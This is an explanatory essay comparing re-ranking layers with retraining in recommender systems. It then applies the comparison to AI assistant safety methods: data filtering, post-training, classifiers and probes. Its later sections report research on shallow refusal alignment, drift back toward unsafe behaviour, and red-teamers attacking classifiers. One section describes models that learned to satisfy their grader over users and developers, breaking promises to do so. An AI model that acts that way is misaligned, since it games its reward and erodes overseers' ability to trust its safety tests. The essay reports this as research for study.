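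"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" suggests training the original model to handle both tasks or building a separate model. For a stakeholder goal, the first option amounts to joint training. But the paper also warns that changing any input to a model can change the influence of all the others, so joint training moves the dependence between the tasks inside the model without removing it.

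Joint training can also spread the goal where nobody wanted it, because other teams often use a model's scores without telling its owners. If the shop's newsletter picks products by the same scores, training the model to favour small sellers also changes the newsletter. Adding a re-ranking layer would not.

The paper argues from experience and doesn't measure how often deadlocks occur. A platform can reduce the risk by having the layer use a fixed version of the model until someone has retuned the bonus for the next version, though the layer's scores will then sometimes be out of date.

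### Two teams tuning one feed

Teams with opposed goals can also undo each other's work, as in the "arms race" inside Facebook's feed. Suppose the shop's delivery team adds 0.10 to the score of every item that ships within a day, and only large sellers' items qualify. The small-seller bonus of 0.16 then gives a net advantage of only 0.06 over those items, and small sellers drop from two slots to one. The team responsible for the small-seller bonus raises it to 0.26 and gets the second slot back. If the delivery team then adds another 0.10, small sellers lose that slot again.

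Only the difference between the two teams' bonuses affects the order, so both teams can keep raising them without either gaining. Each team sees only that its own bonus has stopped working. A single owner of the final ranking could put both goals into one optimization, which would compute a weight for each and show whether the shop can meet both. Joint training has a similar effect, because the teams must agree on both weights before the training run.

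Teams can interfere with each other even when they don't adjust the same scores. Sculley and colleagues describe a web page on which one system selects products and another selects related reviews. Changing one system can affect which of the other's selections users click on, and therefore the other's future training data.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor with full access to the system can answer most questions about a layer more cheaply:

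| Question | Goal in a re-ranking layer | Goal trained into the model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the goal exist? | Read the list of rules | Read the training objective, if the company kept it |
| How strong is it? | Compare the bonus with typical gaps between scores | Test the model, because λ alone doesn't show its effect |
| What does it change? | Rank stored requests with and without the bonus | Train a second model with λ set to 0 |
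| Which users lose? | Compare each user's two lists | Compare the two models' lists, allowing for chance differences between training runs |

Outsiders have far less to work with, even when a company publishes its rules. Facebook first listed the kinds of posts it demotes in September 2021. New America's *Facebook Releases Information on Algorithmic Content Ranking, but More Transparency Is Needed* (2021) called this a good first step, but objected that the list didn't define "demote". A reader couldn't tell whether a demoted post went to the bottom of the feed or only to the middle, or whether Facebook demoted posts that beg for likes as heavily as misinformation. An auditor needs to know a rule's measured effect as well as its strength, but Facebook published very little data on whether the demotions worked.

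A preference learned in training may not appear in any list. When X released the code of its new feed in January 2026, Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher in Hamburg, argued that the release was less transparent than it seemed. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, he says earlier versions openly showed a preference for Elon Musk's posts, while the new model could acquire a political slant by learning that angry posts get replies, without anyone writing a rule. Wiedemann gives no measurements showing that this has happened. But he is right that reading the code can't rule it out, and the ranking weights X published later don't reveal what the model has learned either.

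An auditor with access to the model could measure the direct effect of an author's paid check mark by scoring the same 10,000 posts with and without it. This test would miss any advantage that paying authors get through other inputs, such as a history of many replies, so the auditor should also compare the exposure of similar posts by paying and non-paying authors.

### The Digital Services Act

Some duties in the European Union's Digital Services Act are easier to meet with a re-ranking layer, though the Act requires neither re-ranking nor retraining. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A shop could write "we give new sellers extra weight" under either approach. The article doesn't require exact numbers, so a seller couldn't tell whether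 the extra weight is enough to matter.

The Act also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year whether their services contribute to systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights, and to take effective measures against those risks. Adapting the recommender is one of the measures the Act lists. A platform can test such a change more easily if it is a re-ranking layer, because staff can switch the layer off for some users.

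These large platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. If the stakeholder goal is only in the personalized model, it won't apply to anyone who switches to that version, but a re-ranking layer can apply it to both.

A platform that demotes a particular post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms must generally give the author a reason. A re-ranking layer that halves a flagged post's score produces a clear event to report, but a model that has learned to score such posts lower does not, and the platform could argue that it never made a decision about the post. Platforms might therefore have a legal incentive to choose retraining, which is harder to inspect.

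Enforcement in 2025 and early 2026 moved faster on features that outsiders can see than on ranking. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, over the misleading check mark, the archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. The decision did not rule on how the feed ranks posts, although the Commission had asked X in January 2025 for internal documents about its recommender and ordered it to preserve records of changes. In January 2026, the Commission extended its investigation to X's switch to a recommender based on Grok.

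The Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026 treated the recommender's strong personalization as part of an addictive design, along with infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications. A regulator can make that case largely from how people use the app. To show that a model was trained toward a particular goal, it would need the old models and their training data as well as documents.

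Yan and colleagues note that the Act doesn't protect users in the United States, and that companies without a legal duty to measure fairness may avoid doing so in case the results make them liable. Their interviewees generally found legal teams easier to work with than fairness teams, because the lawyers joined projects early and gave clear answers. A legal duty might therefore get a goal into the training objective when a fairness team would join too late to do so.

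### Easy to inspect and easy to remove

An auditor can measure the effect of a re-ranking layer by switching it off, but a manager can use the same switch to remove it. Meta took fourteen demotions off its published list in a single quarter. A goal trained into the model lasts at least until the next training run, but platforms retrain often, and an engineer can leave the penalty out without telling anyone. A public list such as Meta's at least shows outsiders roughly when a demotion was removed.

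Neither re-ranking nor retraining can protect a goal that the company no longer wants. Sellers or users who depend on that goal need a safeguard outside the code, such as a contract, a regulator's order or a commitment to publish the expected effect of ending a rule before it ends.

### A separate agent for each goal

SCRUF-D, which Burke and colleagues developed, keeps several goals separate within one re-ranking layer. Its name stands for Social Choice for Recommendation Under Fairness – Dynamic, and social choice is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Each goal has an agent, a small program that measures how well the system is meeting that goal and ranks items accordingly. For each request, SCRUF-D

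1. selects the agents that should take part, based partly on how well their goals suit the user
2. has each of them rank the candidate items
3. combines their rankings with the base model's by a voting rule.

One such rule, the Borda count, gives an item a point for every item ranked below it. For user 1 in the shop example, the base model gives the three large sellers' items 4, 3 and 2 points and the small sellers' items 1 and 0. An agent for small sellers puts their items first, so it gives the same five items 2, 1, 0, 4 and 3 points. The totals are 6, 4, 2, 5 and 3, so one small seller's item reaches the top three.

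User 2's votes are identical to user 1's, although adding a small seller's item loses 0.18 clicks in user 2's list and only 0.02 in user 1's. The Borda count uses only the order of the items, so changing the scale of the scores doesn't affect it, but it also doesn't reflect which user loses more. The selection step can make up for this. If the agent takes part only for user 1 and its vote counts double, both small-seller items enter that list, and the total loss falls from 0.20 clicks to 0.17.

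This design suits a company where different teams own different goals, because each team can maintain its own agent. If the system stores the votes, an auditor can repeat the count without one agent and see which items that agent's votes added. Someone must still choose the agents and the voting rule. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that experts choose SCRUF-D's agents and suggests that each agent could instead represent a group of stakeholders.

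The evidence for SCRUF-D is still limited. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) reports that different voting rules balance accuracy and fairness differently. The paper leaves SCRUF-D out of its comparison because each of its four datasets would have needed specially designed agents and voting. *Fair Agents* (2026), which proposes a similar system for tourism, says that researchers have yet to compare voting rules systematically across different uses.

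### The post-userist argument

Burke has also argued that adding goals to a system designed around the user is not enough. His earlier essay *Personalization, Fairness and Post-Userism* describes a recruiter who clicks mostly on male candidates. The system learns to show more men, the recruiter clicks on them, and the recommendations improve by the usual measures. Burke wants platforms to admit that their recommenders serve other people besides the user.

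The essay also shows why the same exposure goal can affect users differently. A song is just as good for one listener if a million others hear it, but a strong job candidate is worth less to each recruiter as more recruiters see them. A music service can therefore spread exposure across its users in almost any way, while a recruiter may reasonably object if a fairness rule shows the best candidates to more competing recruiters.

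Burke and Sylvester (2024) go further in *Post-Userist Recommender Systems*, arguing that generative software could give platforms a financial reason to push creators out. Platforms that recommend digital goods, such as music, pay creators a share of their revenue, and they could keep that share if software generated songs to suit each listener. If a recommender is designed only for users, there are no grounds for objecting, because listeners get suitable songs either way. Burke and Sylvester conclude that recommenders will remain worthwhile for such goods only if they build relationships between creators and audiences.

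They distinguish post-userist design from multistakeholder recommendation, which adds more parties to the same optimization. In multistakeholder recommendation, giving two slots to small sellers counts as success even if no shopper returns to their shops. In post-userist design, the goal includes a lasting connection between shop and shopper.

The manifesto's economic argument depends on listeners not caring whether a person made the song, and many may care. Burke and Sylvester also accept that software can't yet synthesize flats, restaurants or jobs, so the argument doesn't cover most sellers on a site like Etsy. They propose research on tools for creators and on community governance, but no ranking method. A platform could begin by counting repeat customers or new followers as well as recommendation slots, and use that count in either a re-ranking layer or a training objective.

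## Safety layers on AI assistants: how far the comparison holds

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also have to serve people other than the user. For example, their developers want them to refuse requests for help with weapons or fraud, because that help would harm others. A developer can train the model to meet this goal or put a separate layer around the model, which looks much like the choice between retraining a recommender and re-ranking its output.

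An assistant's core is a language model, which writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by giving every possible next token a probability.

### Where safety enters an assistant

Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. They can remove harmful documents from this collection, rewrite them, or add documents that show good behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such changes as powerful but warns that experiments with them are expensive and slow to give results.

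Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It uses example conversations and reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's replies. Some of the examples and scores concern safety.

When someone uses the assistant, the company can place system instructions before the conversation, which change the model's predictions but not its parameters. The company can also run classifiers that check requests and replies. Some classifiers read the text, while others, called probes, read activations, the numbers the model computes as it works. OpenAI combines several of these methods in GPT-5.6. It trains the models to be safe, adds activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer partway through, and scans certain conversations.

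| Stage | Closest match in a recommender | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Pre-processing, or joint training if added text teaches the goal | The text doesn't record how users responded to the model |
| Later training | Partly joint training, partly re-ranking | It changes the model, but only after the model has learned most of what it knows |
| System instructions | A setting that staff can change without retraining | The model has to interpret them and may not follow them |
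| Separate classifiers | A filter or demotion after the ranking model | They usually judge one reply, not a list |

These matches are inferences, because the studies of assistants don't discuss recommenders.

### Why later training fits neither category

Later training changes the model's parameters, as joint training does. But it starts from a finished model, and reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from it. The training then maximizes

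average reward − β · (distance from the earlier model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Ţifrea and colleagues' later correction for fairness has the same form. If the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best solution gives each reply a probability proportional to

earlier probability · exp(reward / β)

Taking logarithms turns this into the earlier model's score plus a bonus of reward / β. Suppose the earlier model gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.6 and a refusal 0.4, the refusal earns 3 more points of reward, and β is 1. The extra reward multiplies the refusal's relative weight by about 20, which raises its probability to 0.93.

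In theory, this kind of training does what a re-ranking layer does. But no layer could score every possible reply, so training has to approximate the solution by adjusting parameters that also affect everything else the model writes.

Researchers have drawn part of this comparison. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) calls the training that follows pretraining "post-hoc" alignment. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of it as a "wrapper" over abilities that the model still has. But a company can't remove this training to measure its effect, as it can with a re-ranking layer, because going back to the pretrained model would also remove everything else the training taught, such as how to hold a conversation.

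Some developers make the boundary even less clear. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a separate safety model from the pretrained model, then training a single final model to imitate both the safety model and a second teacher. Airbnb's distillation method similarly merges several teachers into one ranking model.

### Safety in the first few words

Later training can take a shortcut by mainly changing how replies begin. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two small assistants. Llama-2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of cases, and Gemma with "I am unable" in 97%.

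The researchers then added a refusal phrase to the start of replies from the pretrained versions, which had no safety training. Depending on the phrase, the rate of harmful replies fell from 69% to between 2% and 16% for Llama-2, and from 85% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma. Safety training could therefore achieve most of the apparent safety by changing only the opening words of a reply.

Safety training had mainly changed how both assistants began their replies. When the researchers compared them with their pretrained versions token by token, the probabilities differed far more at the start of a harmful reply than later on. A likely reason is that a model that always refuses from the first word never produces a reply that starts badly, so the grader has no such replies to score and the model doesn't learn to recover from them. OneRec had a similar problem when its reward for valid output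 covered only the five most likely results. A safeguard that depends on a few words is easier to undo than one that affects the whole reply.

This results from how developers train the models, and they can change it. Qi and colleagues extended the effect further into the reply by using different safety examples, and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) did so by training in stages. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens averaged 9.0 over three models, compared with 3.3 for a standard method. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still calls deep alignment an open challenge.

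### Drift back towards pretrained behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that an aligned model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour when it is trained further. They call this tendency elasticity.

Their theory compares datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a soft spring more than a stiff one, and a small dataset acts like a soft spring:

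size of dataset · change in how well the model fits it ≈ the same for every dataset

If a model has learned from 1,000 times as much pretraining text as safety text, a little further training should disturb what it learned from the safety text roughly 1,000 times as much as what it learned from the pretraining text.

In one experiment, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews started out writing more positively, but became less positive faster and ended up less positive than the others. This rebound was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data.

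In all 27 comparisons in another experiment, training a model back to an earlier stage was easier than training it forward to the next, though some differences were tiny. The theory assumes a particular distribution of data, and the researchers did not test a model through its whole development, so the factor of 1,000 is only a rough guide.

This drift resembles erosion in a recommender, but it has a different cause. An assistant's safety training and its other abilities depend on the same parameters, so training for another purpose can weaken safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) links the drift mainly to training examples that differ most from what the aligned model would write. A developer might therefore reduce the drift by choosing training examples carefully.

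### Safety in the pretraining data

Safety learned during pretraining seems to last longer. Maini and colleagues scored web documents for harmfulness, rewrote the milder ones to explain the risks, and turned the worst into refusals and moral lessons. They pretrained small models on different versions of the data, then gave them similar safety training. After that training, both the standard and safety-pretrained models rarely complied with harmful requests.

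The difference appeared after further training on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| With rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added as well | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text made the model less safe, perhaps because it had never learned how to respond to such material.

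The same study contains the closest equivalent of a re-ranking layer. The researchers put a warning tag in harmful pretraining documents, so the model learned to predict the tag near harmful text. Their search method, SafeBeam, then keeps several partial replies at once. At each step it

1. extends each partial reply with likely next tokens
2. discards the half for which the model gives the warning tag the highest probability
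3. keeps the most probable of the rest.

With the tags and SafeBeam, harmful compliance after the mathematics training fell to 8.4%. When the researchers introduced the tags only in later training, harmful compliance was about 30%. As in a recommender, the layer could work well only if the base model had learned the information the layer needed.

The best training schedule can also depend on whether such a layer will be added afterward. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares models that began receiving safety material after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. Starting after 20% or 60% often gave the safest models with ordinary text generation, but starting at the beginning was best with SafeBeam. A team could therefore choose the wrong schedule if it hasn't yet decided how the model will generate replies.

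### Removing knowledge and adding examples

O'Brien and colleagues had more success with removal. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training. The models then resisted 10,000 steps of further training on that subject, over ten times as many as models with existing post-training safeguards, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

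They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. This would explain why their result differs from that of Maini and colleagues. Filtering knowledge resembles removing items before the ranking stage of a recommender, except that the aim is for the knowledge to be missing, while missing items are usually a problem for the re-ranker.

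Models' tendencies seem to respond better to adding examples than to removing text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training text. They asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of written scenarios. Adding the documents lowered the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%, while removing most text about AI lowered it only to 31%.

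Much of the difference survived later training. After the same later training, and with a system instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the added documents made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the standard model. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

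These scenarios had only two possible answers, so the results may not predict how an assistant would behave during a long task. The models were also far smaller than commercial assistants.

Later training can pass on some of this persistence. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a safety-pretrained model as a teacher for an ordinary one. The student wrote replies and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. Further training on mathematics then raised the student's harmful compliance by 5 percentage points, compared with 11.6 after ordinary safety training. The student also scored 48% on tests of general ability, while its teacher scored 27%. The source of a model's safety training may therefore matter as much as its timing.

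### The cost of separate classifiers

A classifier does not change the assistant's parameters, but it uses computing power and blocks some harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first version increased computation by 23.7% and made Claude refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests. The next version adds about 1% to computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a 40-fold reduction in computation compared with a baseline classifier that reads both sides of a conversation.

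Most of the saving comes from using two stages. A cheap probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier, much as a recommender runs its slow, accurate model only on the candidates that remain. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. Error rates fell further when the system sent about 8% of cases to a language model.

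A safety layer with only one stage would block too many harmless conversations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a probe that catches 93.1% of harmful passages when set to flag at most 5% of harmless records. With one extra processor to run it, the probe reduced the assistant's output speed by only 0.6%. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the same rates apply to whole conversations, the probe would flag 93 harmful conversations and up to 4,995 harmless ones out of 100,000. That many false flags would be acceptable if each flag led to a second check, but not if it led to a refusal.

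The loss can also fall on a few users, as in the two-user example, where one shopper's list took all of it. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company as saying more than 95% of sessions were unaffected. But biologists could hardly use the model for their work, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93% to 56%.

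Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company reduced these diversions by about 85%. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier over several weeks, without needing to retrain Fable 5. Being able to change the added layer without retraining the underlying model is also the main advantage of re-ranking. Anthropic reports fewer mistaken blocks for Fable 5.1 than Fable 5 had at launch, though it still deliberately blocks some harmless uses to leave a margin of safety.

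A classifier that takes its rules from a written policy can be even easier to change. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes one, but adds that it can be slow and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate.

Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but a better assistant can reduce both. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones.

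### Training a model to please its grader

A risk specific to reinforcement learning is that the model may learn to pursue whatever the grader rewards. In OneRec, reward hacking raised a predicted score while time in the app barely changed. A language model can go further by learning facts about the grader and acting on them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, and another copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise.

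| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version depended much more on what the grader supposedly wanted. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, while results changed little in comparisons without a grader. These versions lacked safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

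A model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers behave identically as long as the grader and developers agree. Højmark and colleagues argue that good results on safety tests may therefore not distinguish the two models. So a developer who uses both training and classifiers might keep at least one classifier out of training, because passing a classifier is weaker evidence of safety if the model has learned to satisfy it.

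### Open text instead of a known list

A re-ranker works from a known list of options, so in the two-user example it can compare ten items and calculate how many clicks each change would lose. An assistant with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could write 10⁵⁰⁰ different 100-token replies, but a classifier usually checks only one of them. It can then allow that reply, block it or send the request to another model. When a recommender removes an item, the next one takes its place, but a refusal can leave the user with nothing.

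An assistant could instead write eight replies and let a classifier choose one. That would be true re-ranking, and it would have the same limit as re-ranking in a shop, which can't promote small sellers if none are among the candidates. If all eight replies are harmful or needlessly unhelpful, the classifier can't choose a good one.

The proofs that re-ranking can match joint training give little guidance for assistants because they require accurate scores for the available options. Nobody has a calibrated estimate of how much each possible reply would help the user or harm someone else. This is an inference from the proofs' conditions, not a published result about assistants.

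### People who try to defeat the safeguard

A bonus for small sellers succeeds if it works on average, even though some sellers try to manipulate recommenders. A safeguard against a rare catastrophe also has to work against the most determined user. Anthropic had testers spend more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat its newer classifiers, and they found one high-risk vulnerability. The company could learn little about that kind of failure from an average, such as a share of exposure.

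The risk of a single failure is a reason to combine methods that a recommender team might treat as alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering the pretraining data and adding a later safeguard protected against different problems, and they recommend using several layers. They point out that a company can monitor a model it runs itself but can't control what others do with a model they have downloaded. Safety built into the parameters therefore matters more for downloadable models.

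### Retraining on different data

A re-ranking layer changes the log that the next recommender learns from. An assistant, however, learns most of what it knows from text that people wrote for other purposes, so if a classifier blocks a reply today, the next model's pretraining data will hardly change.

The classifier is therefore less likely to weaken its own effect, but its decisions also don't improve the next model unless the developer trains on them. In the music simulations, by contrast, promoting women led the base model to rank them higher. Assistants may have a slower form of feedback, since Tice and colleagues found that text about AI affects how a model behaves, and a widely used assistant affects what people write about AI. No experiment has measured this full cycle.

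A new model can still disrupt the layer. A probe reads the activations of one particular model, and the same activations may represent something else in its successor, just as a bonus of 0.16 has a different effect when the scale of the scores changes. A classifier that reads only text avoids this problem, but it usually takes more compute and also needs new tests, because the new model may write harmful replies that the classifier has not learned to recognize.
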